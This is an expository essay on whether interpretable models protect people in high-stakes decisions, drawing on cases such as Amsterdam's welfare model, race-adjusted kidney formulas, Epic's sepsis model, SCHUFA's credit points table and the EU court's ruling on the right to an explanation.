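A careful reader could have noticed from the constant β₀ that the label was too common in the training data. When the curves average zero over that data, β₀ roughly reflects how common the label was. A value near zero means that about half the training cases had the label, which is far more than among ordinary applicants. But the reader would have needed to know the real rate from another source, and correcting the constant would not have shown which groups the errors affected.

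Counting errors group by group revealed the bias, and that test works equally well on a black box. It detects only differences between the groups that someone chooses to compare. The city did not compare applicants with and without children. Lighthouse Reports did, and found that full-time parents were already more likely to be wrongly flagged before the reweighting, and that the gap grew afterwards. Hans de Zwart, a digital-rights advocate who advised the city informally, had warned in a letter that the correction could leave smaller groups, such as migrant women, worse off.

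Smart Check is therefore strong evidence that a city can choose a readable model, disclose it, test it at length, and still deploy one that treats people unequally. The city did not run a black box alongside it, so the case does not show whether one would have done better.

### A race coefficient in print

Amsterdam's designers kept sensitive characteristics out of their model, but for two decades the standard formulas for kidney function included race as a feature with a published weight.

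Doctors judge kidneys by the glomerular filtration rate (GFR), the volume of blood the kidneys filter per minute, adjusted for body size. Measuring it directly is slow, so laboratories estimate it from creatinine, a waste product of muscle that builds up in the blood when the kidneys fail. A formula from 1999 used creatinine, age, sex and whether the patient was Black. Its 2009 successor used the same four features. Researchers fitted it to 8,254 people in ten studies that had measured GFR directly, and then checked it on 3,896 people in 16 other studies, as *Estimated glomerular filtration rate in observational and interventional studies* describes. Doctors adopted it worldwide, according to the 2025 review *Kidney function estimation equations*. For a man whose creatinine is above 0.9 milligrams per decilitre, it reads

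GFR = 141 × (creatinine / 0.9)^−1.209 × 0.993^age × 1.159 if Black

Taking logarithms turns the product into a weighted sum, so this is a linear model with very few features. Anyone with a calculator can easily work through it, so it passes Lipton's test of simulatability.

For a 50-year-old man with a creatinine of 3.6, the formula estimates a GFR of 18.6 if he is not Black and 21.5 if he is. Patients in the United States can start to accumulate time on the kidney waiting list at a GFR of 20 or below, so with the same blood test result, he could start only if he is not Black.

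The coefficient had a basis in the data, since Black participants in the studies had, on average, more creatinine at the same measured GFR. *Kidney Function Assessment in African American Patients*, a review for pharmacists, notes that creatinine depends on several things besides the kidneys, including social factors. Race thus played much the same role as sex in the earlier blood marker example. But the correction might not be right for a given patient, because the formula raised every Black patient's estimate by 15.9 percent, whatever the person's muscle mass, diet or ancestry.

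Critics clearly benefited from being able to read the formula, because medical students and doctors could point to a single coefficient and calculate its effect on a patient. Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston dropped the coefficient in 2017 after students campaigned against it, and in 2021 a task force of the two main American kidney organisations recommended a formula without race. In 2023 the American transplant network required hospitals to restore the waiting time that Black patients had lost. But the coefficient had been in print since 1999, and for most of that time its visibility led to no change.

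Nobody could tell from the formula how to repair it, either. Deleting the factor of 1.159 would give every patient the estimate meant for non-Black patients. The researchers instead refitted the formula without race, which changed the other numbers too. It now gives the man in the example 19.7 whatever his race. According to *CYSTATIN C*, this 2021 formula tends to overestimate GFR slightly in people who are not Black and underestimate it in people who are. An estimate that is too low may bring someone onto the transplant list sooner, but it may also lead a doctor to withhold a useful drug.

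Researchers disagree about how much accuracy is lost when race is removed from formulas for kidney function. *Bias and Accuracy of Glomerular Filtration Rate Estimating Equations in the US* contrasts two studies. Inker and colleagues found that a refitted formula without race placed patients in the right stage of kidney disease about as often as before, with a modest bias. Hsu and colleagues found larger bias and poorer accuracy, even after they allowed for other influences on creatinine. Individual patients' estimates can change considerably. Cela, Pinsino and colleagues (2023), in an abstract for the 42nd International Symposium on Intensive Care & Emergency Medicine, studied 30,919 people leaving intensive care. Without the race coefficient, estimates were lower by a median of 8 units for Black patients and higher by a median of 4 for other patients.

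The more promising solution is to measure cystatin C, a blood protein that reflects kidney function and varies less with race than creatinine does. A formula that uses both substances needs a race adjustment of only 8 percent, and race made no difference to the accuracy of formulas based on cystatin C alone in the studies that compared them. This remedy came from knowledge of blood chemistry and from new data.

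Of the four cases, this one best supports the claim that readable models help people find faults. It also shows that a weight proves little about the world, since both sides of the dispute could read the coefficient but still disagreed about why creatinine differed and what doctors should do about it.

### The Epic Sepsis Model

Sepsis is a reaction to infection that damages the organs, and early treatment saves lives. Epic Systems, whose software holds the medical records of more than half of American patients, sells hospitals a model that regularly scores each patient's risk of sepsis. It built the first version from more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*. That version was a logistic regression with a penalty on large weights.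 It was proprietary, so the patients it scored could not inspect it.

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) compared the scores from Epic's sepsis model with what happened in 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. The area under the curve was 0.63, which means that the model gave a randomly chosen patient who developed sepsis a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who did not 63 percent of the time. Guessing would achieve 50 percent, and Epic had reported 76 to 83 percent.

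In the study, about 70 of every 1,000 hospital stays involved sepsis. The model raised an alert in about 180 of the 1,000, and about 22 of those patients (12 percent) had sepsis. It therefore missed about 48 of the 70, consistent with the two thirds reported in Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. Doctors had already recognised sepsis in many of the patients the model did identify. Among 2,552 patients with sepsis, it identified only 183 who had not received antibiotics in time.

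The difference between 0.63 and Epic's figures came largely from how each side defined sepsis. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explained in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic had identified cases by billing codes, which vary between hospitals, and had dated the onset of sepsis to when a clinician intervened. The Michigan team used a clinical definition and excluded scores recorded after a clinician had acted. Epic disputed the study. Singh thought Epic's definition was of little use to hospitals or patients, but he did not think the company's analysis was wrong.

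The model's inputs added to the problem because they included antibiotics, which doctors order when they already suspect an infection. A score that rises after such an order can look accurate without giving the doctor new information. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection may be cribbing doctors' suspicions* (2024) describes a later study, which found that the model could not separate high-risk from low-risk patients before treatment began.

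Here a readable model might have helped. A doctor who saw a positive weight on antibiotics could have guessed that the model was partly following other doctors, much as doctors recognised the asthma weight in the pneumonia project. That would have been a reason to test the model before buying it. The weights would not have shown how badly the model performed, because performance also depended on the hospital, and the first version used the same formula in every hospital. Malcom, in *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, reports worse results where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more common. Across published validations, the area under the curve ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*.

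Epic's remedy was a more complicated model. The second version, released in 2022, adds up many decision trees, and each hospital trains it on its own patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, compared the two versions in 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems:

| | First version (logistic regression) | Second version (trees) |
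|---|---|---|
| Area under the curve, lowest to highest site | 0.65–0.84 | 0.82–0.92 |
| Share of flagged patients who had sepsis, when the model caught 60% of cases | 7–14% | 13–26% |

The second version did better at every site, but Epic had also addressed the earlier faults in method and let hospitals adapt the model to local data, so the comparison isn't a fair test of trees against regression. Hospitals still had to choose their own thresholds, because the score at which the second version caught 60 percent of cases ranged from 14 to 37 out of 100.

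Hospitals have been slow to switch to the second version. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) reports that 125 organisations were using the first version in May 2025 and 78 were using the second. The Epic case shows that a model's simple form does not help people who cannot see the model, and that they can still expose its failures if they have its scores and know what happened to the patients.

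### The French benefits score

France's family-benefits agency, the CNAF, gives recipients a risk score and uses it to choose whose payments to check. The model is reportedly a logistic regression. Outsiders knew little about its contents for years, until the campaign group La Quadrature du Net obtained the source code of older versions and published its analysis in 2023. The group reported that low income, unemployment, living in a poor district, and combining work with a disability allowance all raised a person's score. Campaigners have since taken the agency to court, arguing that the model discriminates against people with low incomes or disabilities. The agency told Lighthouse Reports that it had never audited the model for bias.

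Once the critics had the code, the model's simple form let them name the circumstances that raised a score and calculate scores for typical families without access to anyone's records. This is enough for anyone who thinks the state should never treat poverty as a ground for suspicion to condemn the model, however accurate it is.

The code is much weaker evidence that the model makes more mistakes about poor people. Suppose a person has a 1 percent chance of making an error each time they report their income. Someone who reports once a year has a 1 percent chance of an error that year, while an equally honest person on a means-tested benefit who reports four times has a 3.9 percent chance. A positive weight on receiving that benefit would then predict errors accurately, but it would also direct checks at people because the state asks them for more paperwork. Measuring how often the agency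 needlessly checks people in each group would require the results of its checks for that group, as in Amsterdam.

The French case is good evidence that disclosing a simple model can start a public argument about what the model is for. The published analysis covered earlier versions of the model, so the case is only limited evidence about the version in use.

### Was interpretability to blame?

A defender of interpretable models can reply that none of these models failed because people could read it. Amsterdam used unreliable labels and an unrepresentative sample, the kidney formula used a crude category, Epic trained its model on doctors' suspicions, and the French agency chose a disputed aim. On this view, the remedy is better data and more disclosure, and critics could analyze the models only because they obtained them.

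The reply is right about the causes. A neural network trained on the same labels would have had the same faults, and some of them might have been harder to find. But if the causes lie outside the model, a readable model cannot protect people from them, though officials often present it as a protection. Amsterdam's register entry described Smart Check as explainable and listed equal treatment and effectiveness among its advantages. The pilot contradicted the claims of equal treatment and effectiveness, but not the claim that the model was explainable.

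Disclosure lets outsiders test black boxes as well as simple models. Between 2017 and 2021, Rotterdam ranked welfare recipients using a model with 315 features and 500 decision trees, which was too complex for anyone to read, and sent those in the top tenth for investigation. After nearly two years of requests, Lighthouse Reports obtained the model file and the code, and the city accidentally released training data. To isolate the effect of gender, the reporters made two copies of the data, set everyone to male in one and female in the other, and compared the scores. They tested other features in similar ways and found that the model gave higher scores to women, parents, young people and those who spoke poor Dutch.

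| Model | Form | Who could inspect it | How critics found the fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smart Check | EBM, 15 features | Reporters, on request | Counted errors by group |
| Kidney formula | Log-linear, 4 features | Anyone | Read the coefficient |
| Epic's first version | Penalised logistic regression | Not the public | Compared scores with outcomes |
| French score | Reportedly logistic regression | Campaigners, after obtaining old code | Read the code |
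| Rotterdam | 500 trees, 315 features | Reporters, after nearly two years | Changed inputs and compared scores |

Reading a model revealed the problem when the problem was a rule, such as adding 15.9 percent for Black patients or raising a score for low income. An experiment like the one in Rotterdam can uncover the same kind of rule in a black box, though it takes more skill and requires the model file. Reading a model did not reveal errors that depended on who applied or who fell ill. Critics found those by comparing predictions with outcomes, in Epic's case without using the weights.

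Some useful objections could be made without seeing the model. Amsterdam's Participation Council, a committee that included welfare recipients, persuaded the city to use fewer features and to drop age. It needed only a list of the features, which developers can provide for any model. The council still wanted the project to end. In March 2022 it wrote that scoring every applicant was disproportionate because only about 3 percent of applications were fraudulent, an objection that did not depend on how the model calculated the scores.

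After the pilot, Amsterdam went back to having caseworkers screen applications. The city's own tests had found that caseworkers were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals, as Smart Check had been in the pilot. The city promised a report on human bias in the welfare process, then postponed it several times. No one can plot a caseworker's judgement as 15 curves, but the city can count a caseworker's errors by group, as it can a model's.

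## Secrecy, disclosure and the legal right to an explanation

An institution that calls its model transparent may mean that the model has a simple form, that anyone can look it up, or that the people it affects understand it. Any one of these can be true without the others. Epic's first sepsis model had a simple form, but patients could not see it. The same was true of the French benefits score until campaigners obtained some of its code. Reporters obtained Rotterdam's welfare model, but nobody could read its 500 trees. Even when a simple model is published, a rejected applicant may not understand the rejection.

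### What the reader has to bring

Sokol and Vogt (2023), in *(Un)reasonable Allure of Ante-hoc Interpretability for High-stakes Domains*, argue that calling a model transparent assumes that someone can read it, usually an engineer or an expert in the field. They describe explainability as the result of reasoning about a transparent model in a particular context, which includes what the reader already knows. A person who has the whole model but hasn't done that reasoning can still lack an explanation.

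Software can sometimes do the reasoning needed to explain a model. A large decision tree is open to inspection but too big to take in. A program can find what separates two neighbouring branches that end in different decisions, for example that the applicant would have got the loan with more savings. Like post-hoc methods, the program runs after training, but its answer is exactly true because it comes from the tree itself. Sokol and Vogt therefore care more about where an explanation comes from than about when it is produced. Reasoning helps little in other cases, such as a linear model whose features nobody can name.

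Their position paper has no experiments, but the user studies mostly support it. In Xuan and colleagues' experiment, for example, people understood a map of one patient's risk much better than the full model that produced it.

### A credit score that anyone can add up

A points table requires about as little expertise as a model can, so it is a demanding test of Sokol and Vogt's argument. The German credit bureau SCHUFA now publishes one. SCHUFA holds data on about 68 million people, nearly all of the country's adults, according to *Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (2026), a report by the federation of German consumer organisations (vzbv). Its new score uses twelve criteria, while the old method used about 250 data points, according to PwC Legal. The points for each criterion add up to a total between 100 and 999, which makes the score a generalized additive model whose curves are step functions. SCHUFA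 calls it the first "completely transparent" credit score in the world and says that people can calculate it without statistical expertise.

The claim about calculation looks right, but many people wanted to know why their rating had dropped when neither their finances nor their payment habits had changed. vzbv found this question in complaints that consumer advice centres received between March and May 2026. One man with over €300,000 in available funds and no debts had a score of 695. vzbv used particularly striking cases, so they do not show how common such complaints are.

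People cannot use the published table to explain a drop from the old score to the new one, because they would need both formulas. Others understood a rule but objected to it. One asked what their home had to do with their finances. SCHUFA gives no points to someone who has lived at their address for less than seven months and 94 to someone who has lived there for twenty years. It says this is because its statistics show that people who moved recently have more payment difficulties, but nobody can check that claim from the points.

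Even a table this simple has effects that people may not expect. SCHUFA gives 24 points to people without a credit card. Someone who takes out a first card gets 0 points for six months, then 14, and 23 after a year, which is still one point fewer than before. The sum never includes an unpaid debt that a company has reported, because SCHUFA calculates no score for someone with such a debt.

### How a scorecard produces reasons for refusal

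American lenders must give rejected applicants specific reasons, or tell them that they can ask for reasons. With a scorecard, the lender can subtract the applicant's points on each criterion from a baseline and report the criteria with the largest shortfalls. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official interpretation, *Comment for 1002.9*, accepts as a baseline either the average for applicants whose total was at or slightly above the pass mark or the average for all applicants. Lenders may also use other methods that give substantially similar results. The bureau adds that more than four reasons are unlikely to help.

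Suppose a lender uses four of SCHUFA's criteria and requires 380 points. The applicant has never defaulted, moved eight months ago and has had a credit card for just over a year. Three companies outside banking have made credit inquiries about her in the past twelve months, for which SCHUFA gives 40 points out of 99. The table shows SCHUFA's real points, but the pass mark and the averages are invented. The number in each bracket is her shortfall against that baseline, and a minus sign means she did better.

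| Criterion | Her points | Maximum | Average just above the pass mark | Average of all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment defaults | 264 | 264 (0) | 250 (−14) | 250 (−14) |
| Inquiries outside banking | 40 | 99 (59) | 75 (35) | 80 (40) |
| Age of oldest credit card | 23 | 81 (58) | 40 (17) | 50 (27) |
| Age of current address | 6 | 94 (88) | 20 (14) | 55 (49) |
| Total | 333 | 538 (205) | 385 (52) | 435 (102) |

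Compared with all applicants, her main reason for refusal is her address, followed by the inquiries and the card. Compared with people who only just passed, the inquiries come first and the address comes last, because most of those people had also moved recently. Both lists are true of the model, but they use different baselines. The Shapley values that Chen and colleagues call true to the model would equal her shortfalls against all applicants with the signs reversed, so this more elaborate method also depends on the choice of baseline.

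Neither list is designed to show what would reverse the decision. She needs 47 more points. If she had at most one inquiry in the past year, she would gain 59 and pass. She would have to stay at her address for several more years to gain the 47 points from that alone, or keep her card for about nine more to gain them from the card alone. A letter that listed her address first would therefore direct her to something she can't change quickly.

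The letter may be even vaguer, because the CFPB does not require lenders to explain how or why a factor counted against someone. "Length of residence" is enough. With SCHUFA's points, this vagueness could do harm. A person without a credit card has 24 points, below both averages in the example, so "age of oldest credit card" could appear among the reasons. If the person responded by getting a card, their score would fall.

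A scorecard makes the reasons exact and easy to compute, since each takes a single subtraction. This is an advantage over a black box with many interactions, where the lender must first choose how to divide the score among the features. But the applicant still sees only the reasons the lender selects, and may not learn the baseline or the size of each shortfall.

### What the European court required

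The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions about them. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the EU's Court of Justice had to decide what that phrase means. A mobile phone company had refused a customer, known as CK, a €10-a-month contract because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had automatically rated her as not creditworthy. But the agency sent her a score that suggested very good credit, and told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data equal weight.

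The Austrian data protection authority ordered the agency to explain its logic. The agency objected that this would reveal a trade secret, and lost in court in 2019. CK still received nothing more, because the City of Vienna, which had to enforce the ruling, considered the agency's information sufficient. She went to the Vienna administrative court, whose expert said she needed the data used, the formula, the value she received for each factor, and the ranges within which different data receive the same value. With these, she could have recalculated her own score, much as Germans can with SCHUFA's tables. The expert also wanted the agency to list scores it had produced by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check its account.

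The Vienna court asked the Court of Justice of the European Union how much information the law requires, whether CK must be able to verify it, and what happens when it includes trade secrets or other people's data. The Court of Justice held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data. The agency therefore had to explain how it reached the rating behind the refusal, and why that rating differed from the score it had sent her.

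The court also held that neither "the mere communication of a complex mathematical formula" nor a detailed description of every step satisfies this right, because neither is concise and intelligible enough for the person to understand the decision and contest it. The complexity of a model does not excuse its owner from explaining it. The court suggested that telling CK how far different personal data would have changed the result might be enough. For the applicant in the example, this could mean telling her that she would have passed with at most one inquiry.

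This ruling supports Sokol and Vogt's distinction between having a model and understanding it. It does not require simple models, since an agency can instead change the inputs to a black box and report how the result changes. It leaves open whether a short points table would count as a complex formula. SCHUFA could argue that its table is not one, because people only have to add, but the complaints to the advice centres suggest that some people would need more than the table.

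The Court of Justice of the European Union held that an owner who believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret must give the protected information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the applicant may see. Austrian law had generally denied access whenever it would endanger a trade secret, but the Court of Justice ruled that no member state may settle the balance in advance. Because the authority or court receives the protected information, it can check an explanation against the real model even if the applicant never sees the model. Such a check could have helped in CK's case, where the explanation appeared to contradict the decision.

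The right to an explanation covers fully automated decisions with serious effects. According to vzbv, a 2023 judgment about SCHUFA extended this to scores that largely determine whether a company offers someone a contract. Germany has since passed its first comprehensive law on scoring, section 37a of the Federal Data Protection Act, which takes effect in November 2026. It sets more specific requirements for transparency and for the data a score may use. Individuals continue to enforce their rights under the GDPR.

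### Interpretable models that stay secret

Zhong, Chen and Rudin (2025), in *Models That Are Interpretable But Not Transparent*, take the owner's side of this conflict. A company may have spent heavily on a model that is valuable only while competitors cannot copy it. If accurate explanations would reveal enough of a simple model for competitors to copy it, the company may prefer a black box with explanations that don't describe how it makes predictions. The paper tries to remove this reason for avoiding the interpretable models that Rudin recommends.

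Simple models are easy to copy. Suppose a scorecard has twelve criteria with ten bands each, and a competitor can submit invented applicants and see their total scores. The competitor can work out every possible score with 109 queries, one for a starting applicant and nine for each criterion to try its other bands. Lenders usually reveal less, perhaps only a yes or no. But an explanation can reveal many decisions at once. If a bank tells one applicant that it refuses everyone with an income below $5,000, a competitor learns the decision for that whole group from a single query.

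Zhong and colleagues propose a method, Faithful Defense, that makes explanations narrower than the rules behind them. It works on decision sets, which are lists of rules that each lead to refusal. Suppose a bank refuses anyone with an income below $5,000, and a 19-year-old with such an income applies for a loan. The bank could say that it refused the loan because the applicant's income was below $5,000 and their age was 20 or less. The researchers call this explanation faithful because everyone who fits it would be refused, but it does not reveal that older people with the same income would be refused too.

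The software picks a few of the conditions that the applicant meets, three in the main experiments, so that as few past applicants as possible meet all of them. Finding the best combination is hard in general, so a faster version adds one condition at a time, always choosing the one that excludes the most remaining people. It is guaranteed to exclude at least 63 percent as many people as the best combination would. If an earlier explanation also fits a new applicant, the software reuses it so that the competitor learns nothing new.

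Zhong and colleagues tested the method on three credit datasets by simulating an attacker who could make up to 2,000 queries and then trained a copy of the model. On the two larger datasets, the copies were usually less accurate than when the bank revealed its full rules or padded them with random conditions, and sometimes about as inaccurate as when it gave no explanations. The advantage was less clear on the smallest dataset, which had 480 applicants. Explanations from LIME, the post-hoc method, sometimes protected the model slightly better after 1,000 queries, but they were not faithful. Used as rules on one dataset, they would have refused about 20 percent of the people the model approved, while the new method's explanations made no such errors.

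This is good evidence that a bank can limit the leak without making false statements about whom it refuses, but weaker evidence that applicants receive a useful explanation. The 19-year-old might wait until 21, apply again and get the same answer. Zhong and colleagues defend the extra condition on the grounds that the bank could split its rule into one for people up to 20 and one for older people without changing any decision. The longer explanation would then be a complete rule. This is mathematically correct, but age still makes no difference to the outcome. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev consider such unnecessary conditions a defect in explanations, and here the software is designed to add them.

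The method also raises two legal difficulties. The CFPB requires that the reasons for a refusal relate only to factors that the system actually scored, so a condition based on any other feature would seem to break the rule. The European court suggested only one form of explanation for CK's case, which was to say which changes would have reversed the decision, though it did not make this compulsory. Zhong and colleagues deliberately withhold this information because it would reveal which features the model uses. They argue that the law requires explanations but not advice of this kind, and that applicants often cannot change the relevant facts anyway.

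Not every owner needs secrecy, either. SCHUFA publishes its points, although Zhong and colleagues assume that lenders would not use a model that others could easily reconstruct. About a quarter of the companies that used SCHUFA's older industry scores have adopted the new one, and SCHUFA expects about half of its customers to use it by the end of 2026. SCHUFA can publish the points partly because a competitor with the same table would still lack its records on 68 million people. A small lender whose main asset is its formula would lose more by publishing it. Publication can also affect the people being scored. Some told the advice centres that they felt they had to avoid changing providers to protect their score, though vzbv doesn't report how many.

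## The case for simple models on tabular data

As the European court reads it, the GDPR lets a company keep a complex model if the company can explain its decisions. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, had already criticised the regulation for requiring an explanation but not an interpretable model. Rudin also found it unclear whether the explanation had to be accurate. The paper's own argument is about high-stakes decisions, such as those on parole and medical treatment:

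1. Post-hoc explanations of a black box are not faithful to what it computes.
2. An interpretable model is its own explanation, and that explanation is faithful.
3. On structured data with meaningful features, interpretable models are often about as accurate as black boxes.
4. So people who make high-stakes decisions should use interpretable models.

"Structured data" here means tables whose columns people understand, such as income or age.

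The claim that explanations of black boxes are unfaithful rests partly on logic. If an explanation matched the black box on every case, it could replace the black box. A separate explanation must therefore be wrong on some cases. If it agrees with the black box on 90 percent of cases, a prisoner who is refused parole can't tell whether their case is among the other 10 percent.

An explanation can also match a model's outputs but give the wrong reasons for them. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, found that race had an effect, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may use only age and criminal history, which are correlated with race. The misleading explanation was itself a linear model, and the mistake was to read its weight on race as a fact about COMPAS.

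Rudin also argues that models with fewer inputs are less exposed to typing errors. COMPAS uses more than 130 facts about each person. If staff mistype 1 percent of them, 73 percent of forms will contain at least one error, compared with 3 percent for a model that uses three facts. This is a good argument for using few features, but a linear model with 130 features would have the same problem.

### What Rudin counts as interpretable

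Rudin says that interpretability depends on the domain and that no single definition can cover it, and does not claim that every linear model is interpretable. An interpretable model usually has a restricted form that makes it useful to someone or makes it obey what experts know, for example that risk must never fall as a certain feature rises. For tables, Rudin often measures interpretability by sparsity, because people can handle only about seven things at once. A small number of pixels would mean nothing in a photograph, so there Rudin recommends networks that compare parts of a picture with parts of training pictures, such as the head of a typical sparrow.

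Under this definition, some of the evidence in earlier sections does not count against the argument. Rudin need not call Lipton's regression with 1,040 features interpretable, so it is not a counterexample. But the definition also makes the accuracy claim harder to establish, because a test has to use models small enough for their readers to understand, and additive models in benchmarks often have far more than seven terms.

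### The asthma curve

The strongest evidence for reading a model comes from the pneumonia records. About twenty years after the original project, Caruana and colleagues returned to them and trained a GAM with pair terms to predict who would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home. They trained it on 9,847 patients and tested it on another 4,352. The model had 46 features and 56 terms, few enough for a doctor to inspect them all. The curve for asthma again lowered the predicted risk.

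The first sign of this pattern came in the 1990s, from a program that learned if-then rules. Caruana (2017), in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, recalls asking the doctors about the rule at the next project meeting. They thought the pattern was probably real. Asthmatics receive intensive care, and they probably also notice breathing trouble early and reach care sooner. Sending them home would remove the treatment that had kept them alive.

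The repair is simple in a GAM. Because each curve averages zero over the training data, deleting one leaves the average prediction about right. Suppose the asthma curve subtracts 0.4 from a patient's log-odds of dying (the figure is invented). About 10.9 percent of the patients in the records died. An asthmatic whose other terms sum to zero would get a risk of 7.6 percent, and deleting the curve would raise this to 10.9 percent. A doctor who believes asthma adds danger could redraw the curve to add 0.4, making the risk 15.4 percent.

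The records contain too few asthmatics who went without prompt care to show which of these figures is right. The doctors had to use knowledge from outside the data to recognize that asthma is dangerous, explain the pattern and choose the size of the correction. They also had to know what the model was for. Caruana points out that an insurer setting aside money for future treatment should leave the curve unchanged, since asthmatics in the records did die less often. The repaired model would probably score slightly worse on the old records, so the usual accuracy test cannot confirm that the repair was right.

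Caruana recommends keeping features such as asthma in the data and editing the finished model, rather than leaving them out, probably because other features would absorb the missing feature's effect. The records also include wheezing and chronic lung disease, and a model without asthma could lower the predicted risk for patients who have those conditions. Correlated features can share an effect even when asthma is included, so deleting only the asthma curve may leave part of the problem in the model.

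The GAM also exposed patterns that the rule learner had missed. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain both lowered the predicted risk, perhaps for the same reason as asthma. An odd shape in the heart rate curve led the researchers to discover that nobody in the data had a recorded rate between 40 and 120, apparently because someone had entered all normal rates as zero.

Other edits are less certain. The curve for age falls above 100, where there are very few patients, and in slides for a talk Caruana (2022) removes the drop by forcing the curve never to fall. The original paper describes the drop as probably due to chance, but notes that people who reach such an age may be unusually robust, in which case the edit would remove a real effect.

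### Would a black box have hidden it?

The project's neural networks had almost certainly learned the asthma pattern too, and the team knew several ways to correct it, such as retraining without asthmatics. The team rejected the networks because they might have learned similar patterns that nobody had found. For example, a network might have learned that pregnancy lowers risk if pregnant women also received more aggressive treatment.

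A team today could search a black box for such patterns by changing one feature at a time and recording how the output changes, as reporters did with Rotterdam's welfare model. With 46 features, this would take little work and would probably reveal the asthma pattern. It would be less reliable for patterns that depend on several features at once, because there are too many combinations to check by hand. The advantage of a GAM's restricted form is that a model with ten pair terms can't contain any pattern outside its 56 plots.

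The history also supports a more modest use of readable models, as a check on the data. The rule learner was never the most accurate candidate, but it gave the team reason to distrust the networks, because both had learned from the same records. A hospital could use a GAM to find and correct faults in its data, then deploy a black box. This is less safe than deploying the GAM, because the black box might still have learned something the GAM could not represent, but it can be worth the risk if the black box is much more accurate.

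The advantage shrinks as a model grows. In the same paper, a GAM that predicted which patients would return to hospital within 30 days had 3,956 features and more than 4,000 terms. The researchers showed the six terms that contributed most to the risk of each of three patients. Those contributions are exact, unlike those in a post-hoc approximation, but six terms explain only part of a prediction, and a fault like the asthma curve could easily be among the thousands of terms that nobody examined.

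### How large is the accuracy gap?

Caruana and colleagues lost no accuracy by using a GAM on the pneumonia data. With pairwise interaction terms, the GAM had an area under the curve of 0.858, compared with 0.846 for a random forest and 0.843 for logistic regression. On the hospital readmission data, it scored 0.783, compared with 0.784 for the best black-box model and 0.752 for logistic regression.

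Older comparisons on many datasets also found that simple models often predict nearly as well as complex ones. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) cites David Hand's finding that simple models often reach more than 90 percent of the predictive power of complex ones. In *GAM(e) Changer or Not?* (2022), Zschech, Weinzierl and colleagues compared five kinds of additive model with six common methods on twelve datasets, mostly at default settings. Black boxes did best on eight datasets, but the researchers considered the differences marginal and concluded that there is no strict trade-off between accuracy and interpretability.

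The table gives some of their results. The F1-score combines the share of a model's positive predictions that are correct with the share of actual positives it finds, and higher is better. The root mean square error (RMSE) is a typical size of error, so lower is better.

| Task | Measure | Linear or logistic regression | EBM | Best black box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repayment of credit (FICO) | F1 | 0.718 | 0.725 | 0.722 |
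| Airline satisfaction | F1 | 0.875 | 0.945 | 0.963 |
| Violent crime rates | RMSE | 0.312 | 0.311 | 0.319 |
| California house values | RMSE | 0.352 | 0.181 | 0.163 |
| Bike rentals per hour | RMSE | 0.499 | 0.060 | 0.041 |

On the credit and crime data, even the linear models do about as well as anything else. The credit result agrees with Rudin's experience in a 2018 FICO contest on the same data. The contest asked entrants to build a black box and then explain it, but Rudin's team won a prize with an additive model that was just as accurate.

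A small difference in error can mislead. On the bike rental data, the EBM's error is only 0.019 larger than that of XGBoost, a method that adds up many decision trees, but that is a 46 percent increase. The linear model's error is twelve times that of XGBoost. The claim that interpretable models are as accurate is therefore much safer for EBMs than for the linear models that people find easiest to calculate.

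Later studies tuned the models more carefully. Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2026), in *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-Off*, compared seven additive models with seven common alternatives on twenty datasets, using 68,500 runs, and again found no strict trade-off. The benchmark by Billa and colleagues is larger but compares interpretable models only with each other. In that benchmark, EBMs and symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula, were the best at predicting quantities, while no method was consistently best at yes-or-no predictions. These results can help a bank that has already decided to use a readable model, but they don't show whether the bank loses accuracy by that decision.

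Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025) ran a harder test in *TabArena*. They examined 1,053 datasets from earlier benchmarks and kept the 51 that represented real prediction tasks on tables. They tried up to 200 settings for each model and worked with the developers of many of the models. When they tuned each model and combined several versions of it, the best neural networks did at least as well as tree methods such as XGBoost. One of the benchmark's measures, improvability, is the percentage by which the best method's error on a dataset is lower than a given model's, averaged over datasets.

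Suppose, for illustration, that an EBM's improvability on one dataset is 10 percent, where error is 1 minus the area under the curve (AUC). An EBM with an AUC of 0.850 has an error of 0.150. Reducing that error by 10 percent gives 0.135, or an AUC of 0.865. Many hospitals would accept that 0.015 loss in return for a model they can inspect and repair, but a lender with millions of customers might not.

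### Pretrained models for tables

The best methods have improved since then. Many of the leaders are now tabular foundation models, which are neural networks trained in advance on huge numbers of tables, often artificial ones. A bank can give such a network the records of its past borrowers and a new applicant, and the network predicts that applicant's outcome without further training. *TabAbax* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes one that ranked 11th of 99 methods on TabArena in October 2026, with an Elo rating of 1,676.

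A lead of 400 Elo points corresponds to winning ten comparisons for every one lost, according to *TabPFN-3* (2026), a report on a similar network. A random forest with default settings is fixed at 1,000, so TabAbax should beat it about 98 percent of the time. Elo doesn't measure how large the wins are. *Lost in Aggregation* (2026) gives this as a reason for using it, since it keeps datasets with large errors from dominating the ranking. But someone choosing between an EBM and a pretrained network also needs to know the size of the difference.

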